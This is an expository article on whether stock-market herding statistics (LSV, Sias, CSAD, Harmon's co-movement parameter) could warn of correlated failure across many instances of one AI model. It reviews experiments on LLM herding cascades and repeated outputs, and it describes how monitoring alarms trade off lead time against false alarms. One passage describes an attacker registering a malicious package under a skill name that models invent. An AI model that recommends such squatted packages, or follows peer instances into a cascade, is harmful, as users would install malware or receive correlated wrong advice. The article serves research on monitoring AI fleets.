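# Stock-market herding measures as early warnings of correlated failure among instances of one AI model

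## Herding, common causes and correlated failure

Investors herd, in economists' use of the term, when they buy or sell because other investors are doing so. Economists look for herding in records of trades and prices, using statistics that measure whether a group acts alike more than chance or its members' own information would explain. A company that runs an AI model has reason to look for the same pattern, because it may have thousands of copies of the model working for different customers, and those copies can fail together. If a herding statistic rose before they failed, the company would have time to step in.

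A thousand copies of one model, each helping a different programmer, might all recommend an add-on that does not exist. If the copies can see a running tally of earlier recommendations, a few early copies may happen to invent the name, and the rest may follow because the tally makes it look popular. The same thing could happen without any copy seeing the others' recommendations, if the model tends to produce that name whenever someone asks that question. The list of recommendations could be identical in both cases, but hiding the tally would stop the copying without changing the shared tendency.

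Experiments have produced both situations. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of copies recommend songs from a list of 48 new ones, based on titles and lyrics. When the copies chose alone, two random halves of a population gave nearly the same shares to each song. When they saw the running counts, eight parallel populations with the same model and the same songs drifted towards different favourites. When the list was also in order of popularity, the choices of the first 30 copies predicted later shares better than the songs' independent appeal did, in all 13 models.

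*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) gives evidence of the shared tendency. It examined the names that models invent when someone asks for a "skill", a small package of instructions that an AI agent can load. The researchers ran 500 requests ten times on each of seven systems. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, it gave the same name in all ten runs in 53% of cases. In one case it offered "citation-compass" every time, though the real skill was "citation-chasing-mapping". If an attacker registered a malicious package under the invented name, many copies of the model could recommend it. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were much less consistent and repeated their most common invention only 1.5 to 2 times in ten.

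### One model, many instances

An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own instructions, inputs and history. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to a user and a context window, the text the model works from, so one chat session is roughly one instance. A fleet is many instances of the same model deployed at the same time. Fleets already handle money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts, each with its own agent on the same Qwen model, trading cryptocurrency for 21 days.

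Every instance in a fleet has the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input text into output. The model uses them to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, given the text so far. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two instances can therefore produce different outputs because their inputs or their random draws differ.

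Chan and colleagues treat separate instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something shared, such as one user's bank account. This is a weaker property than statistical independence, and random sampling does not make the instances' answers statistically independent. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six commercial systems for six random numbers between 1 and 49, 200 times each, with a fresh context for every call. Almost 14 million tickets are possible, so the chance of any repeat in 200 fair draws is about 1 in 703. Each system's most common ticket made up between 22.5% and 68% of its valid answers. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna gave only eight different tickets in 200 answers. Żatuchin did not check whether the providers were serving stored answers to repeated questions, which would produce the same pattern, so the figures may overstate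 how concentrated the models' own answers are.

Still, instances of one model can act differently, and how often they agree can depend on a single word. In the lottery test, xAI's grok-4.5 gave its most common ticket in 8% of answers when asked for "random numbers" and in 72% when asked for "lottery numbers". Real instances differ in far more than one word because they have different users, documents and past conversations, and an attacker may have hijacked some of them. Even identical inputs do not guarantee identical decisions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, cites a replay experiment on finance tasks in which frontier models were between 50% and 96% repeatable.

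It matters for safety whether the instances' mistakes coincide. Correlated failure means that many instances fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each of three instances gets 5% of tasks wrong. If their errors are independent, all three fail on the same task about once in 8,000 tasks. If a common flaw causes every error, all three fail on one task in twenty, and the second and third instances add nothing as a check on the first.

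Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested this and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes in the same hard places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents using 23 different models, and again found substantial common failure. Instances of a single model differ even less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the point to whole industries, where a fault in one widely used model can reach every application that depends on it.

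Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put the cost of correlation into a formula. Take $N$ agents and look only at the part of each agent's action that does not push towards the right answer. Let that part have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between any two agents. The variance of the group's average is then

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

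Adding agents shrinks the left-hand term towards zero but leaves $\rho\,\sigma^2$ unchanged. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand instances have about half the variance of one instance, and so do a million. Ross and colleagues estimated this floor at 0.010 for seven different models, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. They did not estimate the floor for instances of one model.

### Herding and common response

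*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) defines herding by comparing what an investor does with what she would have done without knowing others' decisions. She herds if she would have invested but doesn't after finding that others stayed out, or if she would not have invested but does after learning that others are investing. More generally, herding is acting like others because they act that way, against or beyond one's own information. For an instance of an AI model, its own information is its inputs, excluding anything it has picked up from its peers.

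Common response is acting alike without imitation. Bikhchandani and Sharma call it "spurious herding", giving the example of a sudden rise in interest rates that makes stocks less attractive, so that many investors sell in the same week. For AI models the category has to be wider than in finance. Instances may respond alike because they received the same news, or because the same weights incline them to the same answer whatever the news. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction between imitation and common response in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They use "conformity bias" for agents reinforcing one another's errors while interacting, and "monoculture collapse" for agents built on the same or similar models failing on the same inputs.

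Records of trades rarely show whether investors herded or responded to a common cause. Bikhchandani and Sharma think it may even be impossible to tell the two apart, because so many things can affect an investment decision and the data do not include the motive. An analyst can try to subtract the effect of public news, but must first decide which news is relevant and how to measure it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) made a similar criticism of earlier empirical work, which looked for clusters of trades and treated them as herding. A herding index is any statistic that measures how far a group's actions converge beyond a stated baseline, so a high value does not by itself establish that anyone herded.

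### An information cascade, step by step

Even sensible investors can herd. Bikhchandani and Sharma show this with people who decide one after another whether to buy an asset. Each person has a private signal about the asset's quality and can see what earlier people did, but not their signals. Suppose the signals are 70% accurate, and good and bad assets are equally common.

Angela decides first. Her signal is good, which raises the chance that the asset is good from 50% to 70%, so she buys. Bob sees her buy and infers that her signal was good. His own signal is also good, which raises the chance to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, so he buys too.

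Claire's signal is bad. Suppose she knows that Angela and Bob both bought on good signals. A good asset would produce this set of signals with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and a bad asset with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The chance that the asset is good is therefore 0.147 / 0.210, which is 70%. Her bad signal cancels one of the good ones, leaving her with the same estimate as Angela. She buys, although from her own signal alone she would have put the chance at 30% and not bought.

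In Bikhchandani and Sharma's own version, an investor whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin, so Claire knows that Bob might have bought despite a bad signal. This lowers her estimate to about 57%, which is still high enough for her to buy.

David, who is next, learns nothing from Claire's purchase, because she would have bought whatever her signal was. He is in the same position as she was, so he buys too, as does everyone after him. A thousand purchases can therefore reflect only two people's signals. The outcome depends on the order of the signals. If two good signals come before two bad ones, everyone buys, but if the two bad ones come first, nobody does. When each signal is 70% accurate, roughly a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice, hardly better than the 30% error rate of one person deciding alone. A thousand people who pooled their signals would almost never be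 wrong.

The example assumes a fixed price. If Angela's purchase raised the price, Bob would think the asset too expensive if he had a bad signal, and he would not buy. Everyone could infer his signal from his decision, so no cascade would start. Herding can still occur in such a market when traders are unsure how well informed the others are.

In theory, a little new information will break a cascade, because so little evidence supports it. This seems to hold better for people than for language models. Hashemi and colleagues modelled their song test on an older experiment with human listeners, in which popularity moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups. Among the language models, movement in that direction averaged near zero when the list was in order of popularity. The comparison is loose because the people heard music while the models read lyrics. Models also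 do not always follow the crowd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own signals more often than finance professionals had, but began to cascade when they were instructed to maximise profit and cascading was profitable.

### What an early warning has to deliver

The song populations diverged with no outside push. Every count started at zero, and the copies' reactions to one another caused the divergence. A correlated failure that builds up this way is self-generated, while others have an outside trigger. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, that miss a new scam together because the base model misreads its wording. The agents' decisions before the scam appears contain no trace of this failure, so a statistic computed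 from them cannot reveal it, though testing the model on unusual wording might. A self-generated failure takes time to build and should leave signs in the instances' actions as it does. Herding indices have their best chance of giving early warning of self-generated failures and of mixed cases, where a bad input starts the trouble and imitation spreads it.

An early-warning signal is a measurement that crosses a set threshold before a failure, early and reliably enough for someone to act on it. The lead time is the interval between the alarm and the failure. The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful periods in which the alarm still fires, and a miss is a failure that comes without an alarm. Lead time, false alarms and misses trade off against one another. *GeomHerd* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms on simulated traders. A sensitive setting gave a median lead of 272 simulation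 steps, while a stricter one gave fewer false alarms but a shorter lead. Another detector in the paper fired 318 steps ahead but caught only 65% of the runs in which traders influenced one another strongly enough to produce herding.

An alarm with a low false-alarm rate can still be useless if failures are rare. If a fleet fails on one day in a hundred, an alarm that catches 80% of failures and fires on 5% of ordinary days will give 8 true warnings and about 50 false ones over a thousand days. An operator who pauses the fleet at every alarm will be wrong about six times out of seven, and will probably start ignoring the alarm.

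The alarms in Yang and colleagues' test predicted when the traders' alignment would pass a threshold. They therefore warned of agreement, which is often harmless. A thousand instances that all name Paris as the capital of France have not failed. Ross and colleagues filled simulated markets with traders running on one model at a time. When the traders received mixed and harmless commentary, every order they placed pushed the price towards the asset's true value. The researchers then used the commentary to tell all the traders that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the average gap between price and true value rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The traders had a common source in both conditions, and only the quality of that source changed.

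Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that correlated failure can be indistinguishable from genuine agreement in the outputs. It suggests treating unanimity on ambiguous or novel questions as a warning sign. That is sensible, but it requires some idea of how much agreement is warranted on a given question, and nobody has measured that for most of what a fleet does.

Researchers have tested in controlled experiments whether language models follow one another, and have tried herding alarms on simulated traders. Ren and colleagues found no study that applies the best-known trade-based herding measure to AI agents trading live. The claim that a herding alarm would work for a deployed fleet is still an inference from those experiments.

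## How herding is measured from trades and returns

Economists mostly measure herding in one of two ways. They can count how many investors bought a stock and how many sold it, which requires records of individual investors' trades. Or they can use prices alone and check whether different stocks' returns (their percentage gains or losses over a period) stay unusually close together when the whole market moves sharply.

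### Counting buyers and sellers

The best-known trade-based measure comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, and economists call it the LSV measure after their initials. For one stock in one quarter, it counts the investors who increased their holding, $B$, and those who reduced it, $S$. It then compares the buyers' share with $p$, the share of buyers across all stocks in that quarter:

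$$H = \left|\frac{B}{B+S} - p\right| - AF .$$

$AF$ adjusts for chance. Investors who decide independently usually split unevenly, just as ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. $AF$ is the average gap between the share of buyers and the baseline that chance alone would produce. The calculation multiplies each possible gap by its probability and adds the results. With a baseline of 50%, $AF$ is 0.123 for ten investors and 0.040 for a hundred.

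Suppose 8 of 10 investors bought a stock in a quarter when half of all changes in holdings were purchases. The gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Subtracting 0.123, the average gap expected by chance if the 10 investors decided independently, leaves a score of 0.177. The score would be the same if 8 of the 10 had sold, because the formula ignores direction. An even split would score −0.123. A single score therefore means little, so researchers average scores over many stocks and periods. If everyone decides independently, the average should be close to zero.

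Subtracting $p$ removes any movement that affects all stocks equally. If 80% of investors in every stock are buying, a stock with 8 buyers out of 10 shows no excess. Lakonishok and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure herding into or out of the stock market as a whole. The same subtraction would hide a fault that pushed a fleet of AI agents in one direction on every task at once.

The researchers used the quarterly holdings of 769 American pension and endowment funds from 1985 to 1989. The funds had only 341 managers between them, and funds with the same manager usually held nearly the same stocks, so the researchers counted all of a manager's funds as one. Otherwise one firm's decision, carried out in several portfolios, would have looked like agreement among investors. Anyone who applies the measure to instances of one AI model has to decide whether to count each instance separately,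 like a manager, or to group them, like funds with the same manager.

The average score was 0.027. With a baseline of 50%, this means 52.7% of managers traded a stock in one direction and 47.3% in the other. The median was just 0.001. The researchers had expected more herding, since these managers competed for the same clients and were evaluated by the same service. They also tried to use the share of other managers who had bought a stock to predict whether a randomly chosen manager had bought it. That share explained less than 1% of the variation.

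A low score for such a group is informative because herding can only show up in part of a market. Every share bought is sold by someone else, so the market as a whole can't be on one side. The researchers argued that if smaller groups herded separately, such as managers who all favour fast-growing companies, the herding would still show in the overall figures unless the groups were trading with each other, in which case their effects on prices would cancel out.

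Scores were higher for small companies, at 0.061 in the smallest fifth of stocks by market value and 0.016 in the largest fifth. The holdings data fit two explanations. Managers may imitate one another more when trading small stocks, because there is less public information about those companies. Or they may want to get rid of small stocks that have lost money before clients see their portfolios, which would lead them to sell together without watching one another.

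### Who moved first

The LSV measure compares investors within a single period, so it can't show whether some of them followed others. Sias (2004), in *Institutional Herding*, looked at consecutive periods instead. Take the buyers' share for each stock $i$ in period $t$, subtract the average across stocks and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result $\Delta_{i,t}$, and estimate $\beta_t$ in

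$$\Delta_{i,t} = \beta_t\,\Delta_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t},$$

where $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is whatever last period's buying fails to explain. A positive $\beta_t$ means that the stocks investors favoured last period are the ones they favour now. A 51% share of buyers would barely register on the LSV measure, but it can contribute to a high value here if the same slight preference persists.

Investors may keep buying the same stock from one period to the next because they follow each other, or because each of them spreads a large purchase over several periods. Sias therefore splits the correlation between periods into two parts. One pairs each investor's trades with the same investor's earlier trades, and the other pairs them with other investors' earlier trades. In quarterly records of American institutions, Sias found that institutions followed both their own earlier trades and each other's.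 Little of this came from chasing stocks that had recently gone up, and Sias concluded that institutions were most likely inferring information from each other's trades.

Kremer (2010), in *Herding of Institutional Traders*, applied the same split to German data and found that most of the correlation came from institutions following their own earlier trades. The rest of the correlation is not necessarily imitation either. If two banks receive the same report and one acts on it a day later, it will appear to follow the other.

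Kremer had unusually good records, covering every trade that 1,120 financial institutions made for their own accounts in 130 German stocks from July 2006 to March 2009. Kremer calculated the LSV measure with the full data and then as if the data were less detailed. With daily trades and the identity of every trader, the average score was 0.014. Netting the same trades over each quarter raised it to 0.023. Kremer then ignored the traders' identities and treated every large trade as if it came from a different institution, as researchers with anonymous data have to do, which raised the score to 0.046.

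The choice of data even reversed the trend. In the thirty largest stocks, the herding score calculated from identified traders fell from 0.044 before August 2007, when the financial crisis began, to 0.032 afterwards. The score calculated from anonymous trades rose from 0.025 to 0.057. When an institution splits a large order, the anonymous version counts it as several traders who agree. An index for AI agents would have the same problem if it counted actions without recording which instance took them.

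Kremer's results also disagree with the earlier American finding about small companies. Herding was strongest in the largest German stocks and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the smallest. If scarce information drives investors to imitate each other, herding should be stronger in small stocks. Kremer took the opposite pattern as a sign that the institutions were mostly reacting in similar ways to the same things.

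### Reading herding from prices

Few researchers can get records like Kremer's, but Christie and Huang (1995), in *Following the Pied Piper*, proposed a test that needs only prices, which anyone can get. The test relies on differences in beta, which measures how strongly a stock reacts to the market. When the market rises by 1%, a stock with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise by 1.5%. On a day when the market moves a long way, the differences in beta should drive returns apart. If investors instead drop their opinions about individual companies and go along with the market, returns should stay close together.

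Christie and Huang measured the spread with the cross-sectional standard deviation of returns, or CSSD. With $N$ stocks, returns $R_{i,t}$ and a market return $R_{m,t}$ on day $t$, it is

$$CSSD_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_{i,t}-R_{m,t}\right)^2}.$$

"Following the Pied Piper: Do Individual Returns Herd around the Market?" (Christie and Huang, 1995) tested whether individual stock returns were less spread out around the market return on days of extreme market movement than on other days. It found no sign of herding. In the steepest falls, when herding was expected to be most likely, returns spread out about as much as a standard pricing model without herding predicted.

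The test sets a high bar. Since the spread should grow when the market moves, herding could hold back much of that growth and still leave the spread larger than on a quiet day. Chang, Cheng and Khorana (2000), in *An examination of herd behavior in equity markets*, therefore tested whether the spread grows as fast as it should. They used the cross-sectional absolute deviation, or CSAD, which is simply the average distance between a stock's return and the market's and is less sensitive to a few extreme stocks:

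$$CSAD_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|R_{i,t}-R_{m,t}\right| .$$

They then fitted a curve to the relation between CSAD and the size of the market's move. In its common form the regression is

$$CSAD_t = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1\,|R_{m,t}| + \gamma_2\,R_{m,t}^2 + \varepsilon_t .$$

In a market of two stocks with betas of 0.5 and 1.5, a 1% rise in the market lifts the stocks by 0.5% and 1.5%. Each is half a percentage point from the market return, so the CSAD is 0.5. When the market rises by 4%, the stocks rise by 2% and 6%, and the CSAD is 2. The spread grows in proportion to the market's move, so the relation is a straight line and $\gamma_2$ is zero. If investors herd on the day of the 4% rise, so that the stocks rise by 3% and 5%, the CSAD is only 1. The spread then grows less than proportionally, the fitted curve bends downwards and $\gamma_2$ is negative. This is why researchers read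 a significantly negative $\gamma_2$ as herding.

Chang and colleagues found significant herding in South Korea and Taiwan, partial evidence of it in Japan, and none in the United States or Hong Kong.

A related method measures the spread of betas across stocks. Hwang and Salmon (2001), in *A new measure of herding and empirical evidence*, reasoned that if investors herd towards the market, every stock should behave more like the market, so the spread should narrow. They argued that this captures deliberate herding because it depends only on how stocks respond to the market, not on the returns that news about fundamentals produces. According to Kremer, their 2004 paper found more herding in the United States and South Korea in quiet periods than in periods of market stress.

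How well a beta-based herding measure removes the effect of news depends on the pricing model used to estimate the betas. Wang and Hudson (2022) point out in *Better Ways to Test for Herding* that no pricing model fits perfectly, and that nobody knows how much the model's errors affect the result in practice.

### Biases in the standard tests

The two-stock example leaves out news about individual companies. Suppose such news also moves each stock up or down by one percentage point, with equal probability. When the market doesn't move, the CSAD is now 1 instead of zero. On average it is still 1 when the market moves by 1% or 2%, and it reaches 2 when the market moves by 4%. The curve is flat at first and then climbs, which makes $\gamma_2$ positive even without herding.

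Bohl, Branger and Trede (2015), in *The Case of Herding is Stronger than You Think*, showed that $\gamma_2$ is generally positive when nobody herds, so a test that compares it with zero will miss herding unless the herding is strong enough to push $\gamma_2$ below zero. For 495 stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, they calculated that $\gamma_2$ should have been about 1.55 between July 2008 and July 2013 if nobody herded. The actual value was 0.35. The conventional test finds no herding because 0.35 is above zero. But 0.35 is far below 1.55, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

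The benchmark of 1.55 comes from a model that assumes betas stay constant and one company's own news is uncorrelated with another's, so a market that broke those assumptions might also deviate from that figure.

Wang and Hudson reached the same diagnosis and proposed simpler remedies. One is to force the fitted curve through zero, so that quiet days have less influence on its shape. With their new tests, they found herding in many major markets where the conventional test found none on the same data. But forcing the curve through zero can also make the test detect herding where there is none. In the example with company news, which has no herding, fitting such a curve to the days with moves of 1%, 2% and 4% gives a $\gamma_2$ of about −0.06, which the test would count as herding. Some of the herding found in the major markets could therefore come from the remedy. Another of their suggestions,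 running the conventional test only on days with large market moves, doesn't have this problem.

The LSV measure is biased too, because its adjustment for chance always assumes that nobody herds. Suppose ten investors herd, so that each has a 70% chance of buying against a baseline of 50%. The true excess is 0.20, and their buying share will differ from the baseline by 0.212 on average. Chance adds only 0.012 because it moves the share both above and below 70%, and the two effects nearly cancel. But the formula subtracts 0.123, the average difference that chance would produce if nobody herded. The resulting score is 0.089, less than half the true value.

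Frey, Herbst and Walter (2014), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Herding*, showed that the size of the bias in the LSV herding measure depends on the data, and proposed an alternative that they describe as unbiased. Bellando (2012), in *The bias in a standard measure of herding*, explained the bias formally but found that correcting it requires unobservable quantities. Jurkatis (2022), in the Bank of England staff paper *Why you should not use the LSV herding measure*, also proved that the measure is biased and found in simulations that it underestimates herding.

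The underestimate is a problem for an alarm, which has to compare scores over time. With a hundred investors instead of ten, the same 70% chance of buying gives a score of about 0.160, so a group that merely became more active would appear to herd almost twice as much. The index for a fleet of AI agents would likewise rise as the fleet got busier, unless the people monitoring it drew the same number of instances for every comparison. The underestimate is harmless when the question is only whether a group herds at all, because real herding would be even stronger than measured.

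### Separating imitation from common news

Even an unbiased measure would count investors' independent reactions to the same news as herding. If 8 of 10 investors sell a company's shares after it announces poor profits, the LSV score is 0.177 whether each reacted to the announcement or six copied the first two. Subtracting the market-wide baseline corrects for news that affects all stocks, but not for news about a single company.

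Shared methods have the same effect as shared news. Banks use value-at-risk models to estimate how much they could lose on a bad day, and they have to sell when the estimate exceeds a limit. Kremer cites Persaud's argument that banks with similar models will all sell when prices fall or become more volatile. Their sales push prices down further, which raises the estimates and leads to more selling, even though no bank has imitated another. A summary by CFA Institute (2013) of a study of the German market attributes much of the herding there to these common risk models, which regulators often recommend or require.

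Kremer's own results only partly support this. Institutions tended to sell a stock together after it had become volatile, as the models would require. But they also tended to do so after its price had risen, whereas the models require selling when prices fall.

Price-based tests also use no data on individual decisions. A low CSAD means that returns were close together, but one very large investor trading a basket of stocks could cause this, as could a change in how companies' fortunes are linked. The advantage of these tests is that prices reflect everyone's trades, so CSAD can detect a rush into or out of the whole market, which the LSV measure subtracts.

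Chong, Liu and Zhu (2016) applied the CSAD regression to Chinese shares and found herding in both rising and falling markets, with analysts' recommendations among the main causes. But an investor who buys because an analyst recommends a stock is using information that thousands of others also have, so a good part of the measured herding could be a common response to that information rather than imitation.

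Weng (2026), in *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market*, applied such measures to data from 2015 to 2024, using the fifty large companies of the SSE 50 index as a proxy for the whole market. The LSV measure rose around the market turmoil of 2015 and again around the COVID-19 pandemic, as did Weng's own indicator, which detects an excess of very large gains and losses over the last 30 trading days. Weng sets out the CSAD regression but gives no estimate of $\gamma_2$. Weng notes that the measures don't identify motive, and that volatility, common news and daily price limits could all raise the new indicator. In Weng's simulated market, news that spread gradually from trader to trader could make prices overshoot and fall back even without imitation.

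*Is Herding Spurious or Intentional?*, which looks for evidence in analysts' recommendation changes, reports no consensus on whether institutions herd deliberately. One way to address this problem is to start from a theory of how traders make decisions and estimate how much imitation would explain the sequence of trades, as Cipriani and Guarino did in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2014).

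In their model, an event on some days changes what a stock is worth. Informed traders know when this has happened, and each has a private but unreliable signal of whether the news is good or bad. Other people trade for unrelated reasons. The market maker, the dealer who sets the price, doesn't know whether an event has happened. After a run of purchases, the market maker raises the price only cautiously, since the buyers may know nothing. An informed trader draws a stronger conclusion from the same purchases. If the run is long enough, an informed trader with a signal of bad news may decide that the stock is still worth more than its price and buy it, which is herding in the strict sense.

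Cipriani and Guarino fitted the model to a year of trades in one American company, Ashland Inc., in 1995. They estimated that the proportion of herd buyers was 2% on an average day and the proportion of herd sellers was 4%. But the proportion of herd buyers rose above 10% on 7% of the days with news, and the proportion of herd sellers rose above 10% on 11% of those days. They estimated that the price error caused by herding averaged 4% of the stock's expected value.

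This estimate comes much closer to the definition of herding than a count of buyers does, but it relies on private signals that the model assumes and nobody observed. If informed traders in Ashland stock also shared a source of information that the model leaves out, the estimate would count part of their common response as herding. Checking this would require rerunning the same day with the earlier trades hidden, which is impossible with human traders.

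### Data, delay and warning

The LSV measure requires records of who traded a stock and in which direction. It also requires enough traders, so researchers usually leave out any stock with fewer than five active traders in a period. Sias's measure also requires records that track the same traders from one period to the next. For most investors, such records are slow to arrive. American mutual funds generally report their holdings every quarter, and German ones every half-year. Trades that an investor opens and closes between two reports never appear.

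Prices are available immediately, but one day's CSAD can't show herding because the evidence is in $\gamma_2$, which takes a long run of days to estimate. Zhang (2024), in *Power of CSAD-Based Test on Herding Behaviour*, ran the test on thousands of randomly chosen stretches of S&P 500 data between 2016 and 2022. The results became consistent only when the stretches were about 700 trading days long, or nearly three years. Even consistent results may be wrong. Zhang estimated the test's power, its chance of detecting herding that is present, at 59% on average, while researchers usually want at least 80%. Hwang and Salmon's method also lags, because it has to estimate a beta for every stock before it can compare them.

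These delays matter little for describing how investors behave, which is what the measures were built to do. Lakonishok and colleagues wanted to know whether big institutions destabilise prices, and they stressed that herding doesn't have to, because investors who all react promptly to the same sound information help prices adjust. In their data, stocks that managers bought on balance outperformed stocks of similar size by 1.8% in the same quarter, but the gain was, if anything, smaller where the buying was heaviest. A high herding score did not reliably go with a large price movement, let alone a harmful one.

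The evidence is mixed on whether herding is higher before a crisis than during it, as an early warning would require. Kremer's herding score for the largest German stocks fell after August 2007, and Kremer cites a study by Choe, Kho and Stulz that found more herding in South Korea before the Asian crisis of 1997 than during it. But Bowe and Domuta found that foreign investors in Jakarta herded more after the same crisis began, and Weng's indicators rose during the disruptions. Comparing averages before and after one crisis also doesn't establish a lead time or a false-alarm rate.

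## Whether co-movement gave warning of market crashes

In *Anticipating Economic Market Crises Using Measures of Collective Panic* (2015), Harmon, Lagi and colleagues counted how many American stocks rose each day and summarised each year of counts in a single number. They reported that sharp falls in this number came before all the largest one-day crashes between 1985 and 2010, with no false alarms. They also argued that the number reveals panic that investors create by copying one another. If both claims are right, the same calculation could warn of self-generated failures in a fleet of AI instances.

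### Stocks that copy one another

Their model is a network in which each of $N$ stocks is either up or down. Another $U$ nodes are always up, representing good news, and $D$ nodes are always down, representing bad news. At each step, a computer picks one stock at random. The stock either keeps its state or copies that of another node, which could be a stock or a piece of news. Copying another stock represents investors following the rest of the market.

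A market with many news nodes has little co-movement in this model, because each stock usually takes its direction from a different piece of news. A market with few news nodes has a lot, because the stocks mostly copy each other. After many steps, the probability that exactly $k$ stocks are up settles at

$$f(k) = \frac{\binom{U+k-1}{k}\binom{N+D-k-1}{N-k}}{\binom{N+D+U-1}{N}} .$$

The case $U = D = 1$ is special, and a market of two stocks shows why. Suppose both stocks are down. The stock the computer picks can copy the other stock, the bad news or the good news, and only copying the good news would turn it up, so the chance of moving to one up and one down is 1/3. Now suppose one stock is up and one is down. Half the time the computer picks the stock that is up, and two of the three nodes it can copy are down, so the chance that both end up down is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By the same reasoning,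 the chance that both end up rising is also 1/3. Every step is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run the market spends a third of its time with both stocks up, a third with both down and a third split, whereas two independent stocks would be split half the time.

The same balance holds for any number of stocks. When $U = D = 1$, the chance of going from $k$ rising stocks to $k+1$ is proportional to $(N-k)(k+1)$, and so is the chance of going back. Every count from 0 to $N$ is therefore equally likely. When $U$ and $D$ are larger, the distribution peaks in the middle. When they are below 1, it peaks at both ends, so days when nearly all stocks rise or nearly all fall are more common than days with an even split.

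Harmon and colleagues compared this formula with daily returns from the Russell 3000, a broad index of American companies. The yearly distributions were roughly symmetric, so they set $D$ equal to $U$ and estimated only $U$, the co-movement parameter. A low $U$ means strong co-movement. $U$ fell from 5.79 in 2000 to 3.66 in 2001 and 2.21 in 2002. It was still 2.32 in 2006, then fell to 1.77 in 2007 and 1.24 in 2008.

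The formula implies that at least 80% of stocks move in the same direction on about one day in 40 at the 2000 value, and on about one day in three at the 2008 value. Unlike CSAD, this measure does not depend on the size of the price changes, so a day on which nearly every stock gains 0.1% counts as strong co-movement.

Only the decline before 2008 could have been a warning, because the 2008 value includes data from the crash.

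### The alarm and its score

To turn $U$ into an alarm, Harmon and colleagues estimated it from the previous twelve months of data and calculated how much it had changed in a year:

$$R_t = \frac{U_t - U_{t-365}}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of $U$ over that year. The alarm fires when $R_t$ drops below −2 after a period in which $U$ was rising. It then predicts a crash at some point in the next twelve months.

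The study defined crashes as the twenty largest one-day percentage falls in the history of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies. Eight happened between 1985 and 2010: two in October 1987, one in October 1997, one on 17 September 2001 and four in the last months of 2008. The alarm fired four times, each with a year-long window, and those windows contained all eight falls.

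They then applied the same rule to three better-known measures, volatility, correlation and covariance, but looked for sharp rises instead of falls. Volatility is how much the market's returns vary. Correlation is how closely pairs of stocks move together, regardless of the size of the moves. Covariance rises when stocks move more closely together or when their moves get bigger.

| Measure | Crash periods caught | Missed | False alarms | Probability of this score by luck |
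|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.014 |
| Correlation | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.014 |
| Covariance | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.00033 |
| $U$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.000067 |

The last column comes from counting the possible choices of years. There are 14,950 ways to choose four years out of 26, and only one includes all four crash years, so a random choice would have a 1 in 14,950 chance of a perfect score.

$U$ gave one fewer false alarm than covariance, and the difference came in 1991. All three of the other measures gave an alarm that year, and Harmon and colleagues think the Persian Gulf crisis was the reason. They count the lack of an alarm from $U$ in its favour because they think an outside event caused that decline, not investors copying one another. Yet they also count September 2001 as a success for $U$, although the market fell on the first day of trading after the 11 September attacks. They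 argue that the market was already fragile and might have fallen anyway. That is possible, but they are then counting both the absence of an alarm before one outside shock and an alarm before another as evidence for the theory.

The threshold is also easier to reach than "two standard deviations" suggests. If $U$ falls in a straight line for a year, the change is about 3.5 times the standard deviation, however small the fall, so a perfectly steady decline from 3.0 to 2.9 would set off the alarm. Random variation would usually hide such a small trend, but the rule still depends as much on how steady a decline is as on its size.

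### Four events and a rule chosen afterwards

The eight crashes fall into only four clusters, which is very little data for estimating how reliable an alarm is. An alarm with only a 47% chance of catching a crash would still catch four in a row about one time in 20. Similarly, an alarm that fired in 13% of uneventful years would stay silent through all 22 of them about one time in 20. An alarm with both rates would be wrong more often than right when it fired, and the record from 1985 to 2010 doesn't firmly exclude either rate.

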